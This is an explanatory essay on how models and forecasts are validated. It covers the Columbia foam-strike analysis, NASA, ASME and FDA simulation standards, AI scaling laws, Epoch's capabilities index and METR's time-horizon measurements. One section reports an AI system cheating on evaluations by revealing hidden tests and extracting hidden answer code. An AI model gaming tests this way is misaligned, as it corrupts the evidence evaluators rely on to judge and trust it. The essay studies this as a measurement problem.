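In the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003), James Walker of the Southwest Research Institute describes a later predictive model that could have replaced Crater for the tiles. It is based on how foam and tile behave when crushed. NASA and its contractors had no data on this, so his team crushed small cubes of both materials and found that the tile began to crush at 345 kilopascals. In the calculations, a one-inch cube of foam moving at 213 metres per second left the tile intact at 15 degrees but damaged it at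 23 degrees, where more of the speed was directed into the surface. Walker reports excellent agreement with both the earlier tests on small pieces and the full-size shots at the landing gear door. These inexpensive measurements supplied much of what Crater lacked. His calculations for the leading edge were less independent, because he estimated the strength of the panels from the same two shots he was trying to explain.

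Engineers made a separate error in believing that Crater was conservative. They had seen it overestimate damage from small debris and assumed it would do the same for a block with 400 times the volume. But a model's error can change in direction as well as size, as it did for the calibrated pendulum formula. Even a statistical extrapolation of Crater's past errors would have needed some reason to expect the same trend at the larger volume.

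The later tests do not show whether Crater was still conservative at that size. The tile shots did little damage, but none was steeper than 13 degrees, so the speed into the surface was at most 53 metres per second. A strike at 20 degrees might have done much more damage. Engineers therefore had no sound basis for dismissing Crater's result as a false alarm, although it was not reliable evidence of a hole either.

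The test on panel 8 showed that the team's conclusion about the leading edge was unsafe. The main error was in the form of the prediction, since the team had replaced the formula's prediction of damage with an untested assumption about foam. The supposed conservatism, like the X-43A's gain margin, existed only in a calculation. Uncertainty about where the foam hit made the error worse by directing attention to the tiles. Firing large pieces of foam at a spare panel before the flight would have exposed the error.

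### NASA's standard for models and simulations

The board recommended that NASA develop and validate a tool to predict the damage threshold of the leading edge. Lyle's *Test-Analysis Correlation for Space Shuttle External Tank Foam Impacting RCC Wing* describes part of the work behind the tool that NASA used to recertify the Shuttle for flight. NASA also wrote a general standard for simulations, NASA-STD-7009. It issued an interim version in December 2006, the first full version in July 2008 and a revision in 2016. According to the current revision, 7009B, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), the standard originated in a 2004 NASA report and related findings of the Columbia board. A NASA handbook (2026) explains how to apply it.

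The current version contains 43 requirements and rates the evidence for a prediction on 11 factors. Five concern the predictive model itself:

- the origin of the data used to build it
- verification
- validation
- technical review of its development
- management of its development

The other six concern a particular use of it:

- whether the model suits the proposed use
- the origin of the inputs
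- how well analysts have described the uncertainty
- whether small changes in the inputs alter the result
- technical review of the analysis
- management of the analysis

According to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a page by the software company Validas, the levels run from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4. For validation, level 4 requires all outputs to compare well with data from the real system across its full operating range.

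Several factors would have raised questions about Crater in January 2003. Its validation covered only small debris, its use during a mission was new, and its most experienced users did not review the result. Under the standard, the minimum acceptable level for each factor depends partly on how serious a wrong decision would be and how strongly the prediction influences that decision.

The ratings describe the quality of the evidence and do not measure the error. NASA (2010) likewise wrote that the original scale "does not purport to measure credibility". It rated the results and the rigour of the work against factors that affect people's judgement of credibility. Five of NASA's ten centres declined to endorse the proposed standard in 2008. Its requirements apply to a project only when that project's own rules include them, and managers can adjust them with approval from NASA's technical authority.

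The standard notes that analysts can extrapolate beyond the tested range, or validation domain, up to the wider limits within which the model still produces results. To allow for uncertainty, an analyst can adjust the result by a *model uncertainty factor*. The standard calls this "semi-quantitative" because the factor's size comes from past experience rather than data. Nobody had the experience with large foam blocks needed to choose a factor for Crater.

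### Rules from ASME and the FDA

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has separate standards for different fields. *Development and Use of Engineering Standards for Computational Fluid Dynamics*, by Lee, Ghia and colleagues, describes the framework in the ASME guide for solid mechanics. Under this framework, if predictions and experiments disagree too much, engineers revise the predictive model, the experiment or both. Lee and colleagues warn that analysts often calibrate a predictive model to data and then wrongly claim it is validated for similar conditions.

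ASME's V&V 20 standard of 2009, for fluid flow and heat transfer, gives a calculation for each tested condition. The analyst subtracts the measured value from the predicted one to get the comparison error, E. The uncertainty in that comparison combines three parts:

u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_data²)

In V&V 20, E is the simulated value minus the measured value, and u is the combined uncertainty from the numerical solution, the inputs and the measurements. The model-form error probably lies between E − u and E + u. Suppose a simulation predicts 105 units where an experiment measures 100, and the three uncertainties are 1, 2 and 2 units. Then E is 5 and u is 3, the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties, so the model-form error probably lies between 2 and 8 units. This range applies only to the tested condition. V&V 20 leaves accuracy at other conditions to engineering judgement.

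ASME's 2018 V&V 40 standard for medical devices focuses on how much evidence a decision needs. Its users first state the *context of use*, meaning what the simulation will help to decide. They then judge the *model risk* from the harm a wrong decision could cause and the simulation's weight relative to other evidence. A simulation that replaces a heart valve's fatigue tests carries more risk than one that helps choose which valves to test, so it needs stronger evidence. One factor in assessing that evidence is how relevant the validation tests are to the context of use.

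In its 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scales the evidence to the risk of the decision, as V&V 40 does. NASA's standard does much the same with its minimum levels. The FDA guidance covers simulations based on physics or biological mechanisms and excludes stand-alone machine-learning models.

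If the evidence falls short, V&V 40 allows users to gather more, narrow the use of the simulation or give the simulation less weight. The last option would have been the most useful for Columbia. A wrong decision could kill the crew, and the team had almost no evidence about the leading edge besides the ice formula and its own judgement. A risk-based review would have favoured getting pictures of the wing over refining the calculation. But such a review works only if managers accept that the evidence is inadequate, and some of Columbia's managers had decided that the strike was harmless before any analysis began.

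None of these documents quantifies the error outside the tested range. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics faced the same problem when it was updating its guide to fluid-dynamics simulations. Lee and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the update would explain how to estimate total uncertainty in untested conditions but would not recommend specific methods, because the field was still changing quickly.

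Some researchers instead measure how much of the intended range the tests cover. Shaw, Luckring and colleagues review these *coverage metrics*, which generally fall as a prediction moves away from the tests, in *Exploitation of a Validation Hierarchy for Modeling and Simulation*. They object that distance is a poor guide when a system's response is strongly nonlinear. Extrapolation may be reasonable where the response is nearly linear, while a region with sudden changes may need many closely spaced tests. A coverage metric would have placed Columbia's foam far from every Crater test, but it could not have predicted how deep the foam would penetrate.

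## Predicting the abilities of a larger AI system from smaller ones

AI developers extrapolate over even larger factors than Columbia's engineers did with Crater. They cannot tune a leading AI system extensively at full size, so they train small ones, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict the large one's results. In 2023, OpenAI reported an accurate prediction of this kind across a factor of 10,000. But it predicted a training statistic, and predicting what a system can do from that statistic has proved much less reliable.

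### The scaling law

A language system learns by predicting text. At each point it assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and its *loss* measures how poorly it does this. The loss is the average of −log₂(q), where q is the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. If q is always one half, the loss is 1 bit per word, and if q is always a quarter, the loss is 2 bits. A *scaling law* relates the loss to the compute, C, which is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run:

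loss = aC^(−b) + c

The floor, c, is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The coefficient a sets the size of the excess above the floor, and b sets how quickly that excess shrinks as compute grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a local empirical model, because b can differ between ranges of compute.

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives an exponent of b = 0.12 and a loss floor of c = 0.92 bits per word for the losses OpenAI published for GPT-4 and smaller systems. With those values, ten times the compute reduces the loss above c by 24%, and halving it takes more than 300 times the compute.

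Predicting success at a task from compute relies on more than these coefficients.

| Part of the prediction | Kind of uncertainty | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The values of a, b and c | Parametric | More small training runs |
| A power law with a floor | Model form | Runs over a wider range of compute |
| The same training recipe at every size | Model form | Tests of systems trained with the new recipe |
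| The link from loss to success at the task | Model form | Knowledge of what the task requires, and results from systems that can nearly do it |

If the form is right, small errors in the coefficients have little effect on the prediction. An error of 0.005 in b changes the predicted excess by about 5% over a factor of 10,000 in compute. The choice of form can matter more. Fitting the same losses without a floor gives b = 0.067, and this curve accounts for 96% of the variation in the data, compared with 99.99% for the curve with a floor.

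Suppose both curves give a loss of 1.3 bits for some system. For a successor with 1,000 times the compute, the curve without a floor predicts 0.82 bits and the curve with a floor predicts 1.09. OpenAI's data span a factor of about ten billion in compute, a range wide enough to favour the curve with a floor. Over a narrower range, a forecaster might not be able to tell which curve was better.

### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4

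OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting the scaling law to systems trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI then used the fitted curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal company code excluded from the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using partial results. The final loss was close to the curve, but OpenAI published the comparison only as a graph, without a numerical error.

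OpenAI designed its training methods to behave predictably at every size and trained the smaller systems the same way as GPT-4, so the assumption of a fixed recipe was true by design.

OpenAI also predicted success on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from systems with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It used the formula

−(average log of the pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, and α and k are fitted coefficients. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups, according to how well smaller systems did on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

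The formula needs a measurable pass rate, so OpenAI used only problems that every system could solve at least once in many attempts. The forecast could therefore only cover abilities that the small systems already had to some degree. On another task, Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell as systems grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller systems' scores would have predicted a further decline.

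### Ten correct steps

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability *emergent* if larger systems have it and smaller ones do not. They concluded that extrapolating the performance of smaller systems is not enough to predict such abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the score typically stays at the level of random guessing until the system reaches a certain size, then rises well above that level.

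Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jump in ability can come from how researchers score the answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics make abilities seem to emerge, while linear or continuous metrics show smooth, predictable change.

Suppose a task has ten steps, and a system succeeds only if it gets all of them right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of success is p¹⁰.

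| p | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 34.9% |

Developers who have tested systems up to p = 0.7 may want to predict the success rate at p = 0.9. A straight line through the success rates at 0.6 and 0.7 predicts about 7%, but the true rate is 35%. The 95% interval for the prediction is roughly 4% to 10% with 1,000 trials at each of those two points, and 6.9% to 7.6% with 100,000. As with the straight line fitted to O'Hagan's machine, more data narrows the interval without correcting the error.

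A forecaster who knows that the task has ten independent steps can correctly predict the success rate on the whole task, provided that p, the success rate on each step, is predictable. A forecaster who knows only that the overall rate is some power of p can estimate the exponent from the same two results. This is a parametric problem, so more trials help. Taking logarithms also helps, because the logarithm of p¹⁰ is 10 log p, which changes much more gradually than p¹⁰. OpenAI's formula for HumanEval benefits from a similar change of scale.

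But p¹⁰ can also be the wrong form. If p is 0.9 and a more capable system notices and corrects half of its mistakes, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and the chance of completing the task is 60%. Tests on systems that never correct themselves would not reveal this.

A smoother metric may also fail to measure the quantity of interest. The average number of correct steps rises in a straight line, but a program with one wrong step in ten may not run. Someone who needs a working program, or worries about what one could do, still has to predict the last column of the table.

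### Jumps that remain with a smooth metric

The choice of metric does not explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy on one question is discontinuous because the answer is either right or wrong, so they also measured the probability that the system gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. These two measures change continuously, but all three began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain threshold.

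This result makes some abilities more predictable, since a developer who has found the threshold can use the scaling law to estimate when a larger system will cross it. But a developer cannot locate the threshold from small systems whose losses all lie above it.

Chance in the training process can also produce jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares networks trained on addition from different random starting values. Their results fall into two clusters, even on a continuous measure of error. The average may describe none of the networks, so a forecaster would need to predict the probability that a network lands in the better cluster. A developer can estimate that probability for small networks by repeating their training, but can rarely afford to repeat the largest training runs.

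### How often task results follow a curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often a simple formula links loss to task performance. They took published results for 46 tasks and looked for a close fit to curves such as

score = A exp(Bx) + D

where x is the loss on text withheld from training, and A, B and D are fitted coefficients. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved in this smooth way. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. For these tasks, the formula itself was unsuitable, and a more precise estimate of its coefficients would not have helped.

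They then compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used, and three showed different trends in the two sets of results. On BoolQ, one team's systems showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range, while the other team's wider range revealed one. On Commonsense QA, the scores rose and fell in one set but followed a clean curve in the other. The teams had set up that test differently, including the number of answer choices. More data of the same kind would have helped with BoolQ, but with Commonsense QA the form of the relationship depended on how the team ran the test.

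Even the choice of text for measuring loss affected the conclusions. Lourie and colleagues compared systems trained on two collections of web text, using a question-answering task, CoQA. One collection looked better at a given loss when they measured loss on ordinary web text, but the other looked better when they measured it on computer code.

The 39% comes from one collection of systems and tasks. It also measures how well curves fit existing results, which is easier than predicting new ones. But Lourie and colleagues point out that better techniques may make more tasks predictable.

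Later work suggests that predictions are more accurate when developers hold more of the training recipe fixed. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts benchmark accuracy directly from compute, without using the loss. It reports that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law on several popular benchmarks if the ratio of training text to adjustable values in the network is fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes the overall record of such predictions as mixed, but cites evidence that loss corresponds closely to ability across different sizes, network designs and training settings, as long as the training data stay the same.

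However, developers often change the training recipe. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that further training after the main run, such as training to follow instructions, can greatly change task performance. This further training doesn't change the compute of the main run, which is the C in most scaling laws. A forecaster who describes systems only by that compute leaves out a variable that matters, just as the clockmaker left out the pendulum's amplitude.

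The tested tasks are also easier than many that now matter. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that earlier forecasting methods had not been tried on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. It also cites a finding that systems with nearly identical losses can differ substantially in task performance.

Another response is to replace the formula with a trained neural network. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) does this, arguing that no simple family of curves suits every task. Its network predicts future accuracy from earlier accuracy and detailed loss data. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic (S-shaped) curves. It also worked on families of AI systems and tasks not in its training data.

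This is good evidence that fixed formulas waste information, but an average can hide a large error on a single task. If the network were wrong by 50 percentage points on one task, that would add less than 0.8 points to the average error over 66 tasks. The network also lacks a reliable theory, such as Newton's law in the spring and damper example, to show when its predictions will stop working.

### A smooth index with a change of slope

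Combining results from many tasks can hide the irregularities of each one. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, presents an index that combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Epoch plots the best score against the date instead of compute, so the trend being extrapolated reflects better training methods as well as larger training runs.

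Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 systems released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch fitted two straight lines that meet at a break to the 17 systems that set a new record. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after, which Epoch rounds to a 90% acceleration.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, later scored 167. The table compares this with forecasts calculated from Epoch's published figures.

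| Basis of the forecast | Score for early September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Best score in April 2024, rising by 8.3 points a year | 147 |
| Line fitted only to the six records before the break | 152 |
| Best score in April 2024, rising by 11 points a year | 154 |
| Best score in November 2025, rising by 15.5 points a year | 166 |
| Observed | 167 |

Epoch's 90% interval for the earlier slope runs from 6 to 11 points a year. Even a slope of 11 points a year gives a forecast 13 points too low, so uncertainty about the slope does not explain the forecast error. The larger error came from assuming that the slope would stay constant, which is part of the model's form. Six records are weak evidence for any line, but more benchmark results from the same period would mainly have made the estimate of the old slope more precise.

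Epoch notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of *reasoning systems*, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that recent gains on hard benchmarks had come largely without larger training runs. Both observations suggest a change in training methods. A forecaster might have had warning from early results with the new methods, much as knowing about friction helped with O'Hagan's machine.

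Epoch's evidence for a break is fairly strong, but the shape of the change is uncertain. Two lines did better than one in 80% to 90% of repeated resamples of Epoch's data, depending on the statistical criterion. The break could fall anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024, and the analysis did not test a smooth exponential curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared several curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. It found an acceleration in three of four measures, and two separate straight lines did best on those three. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* cautions that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break.

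The later slope has held so far for the systems that Epoch has scored. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record among reasoning systems rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other systems. Its trend gives 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8, which includes Astra's score. This was an easy test because the latest record in the fit dated from June. The November 2025 forecast in the table is somewhat stronger evidence because it reached about nine months ahead.

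Progress at Anthropic may have been faster. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that progress there had about doubled, according to the website Globaia. Part of the evidence was benchmark scores from Anthropic's own version of the index, which included unreleased systems, so those scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

Epoch also re-estimates every score as new results arrive. Both of its tables put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at 150, apparently to fix the scale, but other scores change. Gemini 3 Pro, the record holder in November 2025, went from 154.0 to 153.1, and the much weaker Llama 3-70B went from 119.1 to 122.6. None of the records in both tables moved by much more than a point. Re-estimation therefore cannot explain a miss of 13 to 20 points, but a forecast within one point of the result may be that close partly by luck.

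The steadiness of the trend also depends on how Epoch built the scale. The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where equal increases in score need not mean equal increases in ability. A different scale could make the same progress look faster or slower in some periods.

### What the index implies about one ability

An average score can rise steadily even when scores on individual tests jump. Suppose ten tests each go from 0% to 100% in a single step, one test every six months. The average rises in a straight line, by 10 points every six months. Extending the line predicts the next average correctly, but it does not show which test will jump next.

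FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, comes close to this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored below 10% on the hardest tier. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 88%. Over the same period, the record on Epoch's index rose from about 153 to 162, close to its usual pace. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the jump, because Opus 4.5 did not hold the index record and Fable 5's score comes from a revised set of problems. Still, someone who knew only the index trend could not have predicted such a large change on this test.

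Forecasting one dangerous ability therefore requires results on tasks that need it, preferably from systems that can nearly complete them. Partial success at separate steps may give a warning before the first complete success, as in the ten-step example. The index gives even less information about whether a system will act unsafely, because it summarises what systems can do on tests, not how they tend to behave.

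## Measuring how long a task AI systems can complete

Epoch's index has no natural unit, so the practical meaning of a ten-point rise is hard to interpret. The evaluation organisation METR uses human working time as its unit. It finds out how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which an AI system fails half the time. This length is the system's *50% time horizon*. A horizon of 12 hours means the system has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 12 hours. The system itself usually works much faster.

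Forecasters plot the horizons against release dates and extend the trend. They rely on one predictive model that relates a single system's success rate to task length, and a second that fits a growth curve to the horizons of many systems.

### The curve for one system

In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how far its estimates depend on its statistical methods. Slightly rearranged, its success curve is

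p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and p is the chance that the AI system succeeds. The coefficient h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The slope, β, sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon, for example, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The analysis focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Its 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6.

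METR's suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest took a human one second, and the longest took between 20 and 30 hours. Each AI system typically attempted each task eight times, and METR chose the h and β that made the observed successes and failures most likely. It gave less weight to each task in a large family, so that a family of four tasks counted only twice as much as a single task.

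METR calculates the uncertainty in h with a *bootstrap*. It draws task families at random from the suite, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families and attempts at those tasks. It fits the curve to this sample and repeats the process many times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting values of h. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

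The upper end is so high because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks a system cannot do if it is to put an upper bound on the system's ability. In May 2026, METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

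### The size of each error

The March analysis estimates how much each source of uncertainty could change the 50% horizon of recent systems.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Selection of tasks | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out the public tasks | 7 h 11 min instead of 11 h 59 min for Opus 4.6 |
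| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

To test the shape of the curve, the analyst fitted about ten alternatives, including curves with different tails and methods that assume no particular formula. The reasonable ones gave horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. The analyst also left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the missing results. The best predictions came from a version of METR's curve with the same slope for every AI system. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% below the published figure.

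The 34 public tasks, out of 228 in the suite, matter because developers could have trained on them. Removing them had little effect on most systems' estimates. The large drop for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.5, the previous system, succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The analyst suspects the result simply shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

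The human times are also uncertain. According to METR (2026), people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks listed at eight hours or more, and METR used estimates for the rest. The March analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. Errors of this size probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because overestimated tasks are more likely to be listed among the longest.

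To estimate how much errors in the human times affect the horizon, the analyst added more random error to those times, measured how far the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is uncertain because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

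These corrections overlap, so forecasters cannot multiply them together. Correcting for errors in the human times lowers the fixed-slope estimate by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. Under METR's usual curve, making that correction and also removing the public tasks gives 5 hours 20 minutes, about the bottom of the bootstrap interval.

Other corrections would raise the horizon. METR averages only the times of people who completed a task, which leaves out those who spent hours on it and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. An earlier METR note on the method's limits explained that failed attempts were left out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

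### Why failures on easy tasks raise the horizon

Opus 4.6 occasionally fails at tasks that take a person only a few minutes. The March analyst changed all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and refitted the curve. Although the altered results are better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

This happens because the curve has only two coefficients, so results on short tasks affect its shape at long ones. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on short tasks, so any failure there greatly reduces its likelihood. A failure given a 1 in 1,000 chance lowers the log-likelihood three times as much as one given a 1 in 10 chance. The fit therefore has a shallower slope, which assigns those failures a higher probability. But a shallower curve also falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. The suite has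 no tasks above 30 hours, so it has little data at long task lengths to correct the slope.

The table compares the two curves, calculated from their 50% and 80% horizons.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success, real results | Predicted success, short failures replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
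| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

The curves cross at about five and a half hours, beyond which the altered results give a lower success rate, even though the analyst changed no results on long tasks. The three-hour drop therefore comes from the assumed shape of the curve. It has the same cause as the compromise coefficients in Schroeder and Mullins's fluid example. The effect was large only for Opus 4.6, the system closest to the limit of the suite.

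### Tasks missing from the suite

The March analyst nevertheless considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. The bootstrap interval reflects only the effect of drawing different tasks and attempts, and most of the alternative curves gave horizons inside it. Model form therefore does not clearly dominate the uncertainty in this measurement.

However, the selection of tasks involves two problems. The first is sampling error. If the 230 tasks are a random sample from a larger population of similar tasks, another sample would give a somewhat different h. This is parametric uncertainty, and METR could reduce it by adding tasks of the same kind.

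The other problem is that METR did not draw its tasks at random from the work people do. It needed self-contained tasks that a computer could score, and its designers mostly choose tasks that AI systems cannot yet do but might manage in one or two years, according to the METR note. The bootstrap can repeat or omit tasks in the suite but cannot add a kind of task the suite lacks. Applying the horizon to such tasks takes the prediction outside its validation domain, and the bootstrap interval does not cover the resulting error.

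That error can far exceed a factor of two. The METR note reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because the systems perceived the screen poorly. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and an AI system's success rate, although more expensive jobs should usually take people longer.

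Even inside the suite, human time is an incomplete measure of difficulty for an AI system. METR's results page reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed at another third. The curve predicts a success rate close to 50% for all the tasks in this range, which is roughly right on average but would mislead someone who wanted to know about a particular task. Task length alone leaves out something that affects the result, as in the case of the pendulum's amplitude.

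Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI systems will soon replace many workers. He objects to its contrived tasks and its small, biased sample of human testers. METR's researchers accept much of the criticism of the tasks, and their original paper had already listed several differences between those tasks and real work. On the sample, the METR note concedes that top engineers would be faster than the professionals METR hired. But if METR overstated every human time by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor and the growth rate would not change.

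METR has since tried tasks that depend more on judgement. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks chosen to show how it might affect AI research, including one on conceptual reasoning. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

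The software horizons kept growing exponentially in the same update, so they did not reveal these weaknesses. Sampling error may well be the largest problem for a claim about well-specified software tasks, but the limited validation domain matters more for a claim about research or office work in general. Adding another thousand automatically scored programming tasks would not help much with that broader claim.

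### Runs in which the system cheated

METR had a different difficulty when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It detected cheating more often than with any other public system it had tested in the same standard set-up. METR (2026) counts a system as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

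An evaluator can count such a run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. METR estimated the horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the treatment. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a wider range than any in the March analysis.

The three figures measure different things, so neither more attempts nor a better curve would resolve the disagreement. A company that wants to delegate honest work should treat cheating as failure. A researcher who wants to know whether the system could have solved the task by permitted means learns little from a run in which it cheated. Someone worried about systems getting around restrictions may count a successful exploit as evidence of ability. The uncertainty is about the quantity of interest, which the forecaster has to define before asking whether the inputs or the equations are wrong.

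The two higher figures also lie far outside the tested range. A horizon of 270 hours is nine times the length of the longest task in the suite, so it comes from extending the success curve to task lengths METR had not tested.

### Extending the trend by one year

If the horizon doubles every D days, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(365/D)

METR's trend for systems released since 2023 had a doubling time of 130.8 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, which implies growth by a factor of 5 to 11 a year. Starting the trend in a different year makes a larger difference. The table applies each doubling time to Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon.

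| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | About 43 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | About 83 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | About 210 hours |

METR published these doubling times in January 2026, before it corrected a mistake in its fitting method that had raised some recent horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%, so the fastest rate in particular may be slightly too high.

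The interval of 107 to 161 days describes parametric uncertainty, since it assumes a constant growth rate since 2023. The choice of starting year depends on whether and when the rate changed, which is a question about the form of the trend. After one year, the highest forecast in the table is almost five times the lowest, while forecasts from the two ends of the interval differ by a factor of a little over two.

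For short forecasts, however, the uncertainty in the starting value can be larger than either. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 12 times the lower end. At the rates in the table, the forecasts for different starting years would take about 19 months to differ by that much. Fitting a trend to many systems, rather than relying on a single measurement, reduces this uncertainty only partly, because the systems all attempt the same tasks and so share some errors.

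Cotra's forecast shows how the choice of trend can affect a prediction. In January 2026, she predicted a horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The growth rate since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, but she raised her estimate because progress might have sped up. By early March, she had concluded from METR's result for Opus 4.6 that her forecast was much too low.

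The November results appear to support a faster trend than the one since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that recent systems, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Astra came out seven months after Opus 4.6, and extrapolating the three rates in the table to that date gives 25, 36 and 62 hours. A working week of about 40 hours is closest to the 36 hours given by the trend since 2023. This is a weak test, because the figure is second-hand and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

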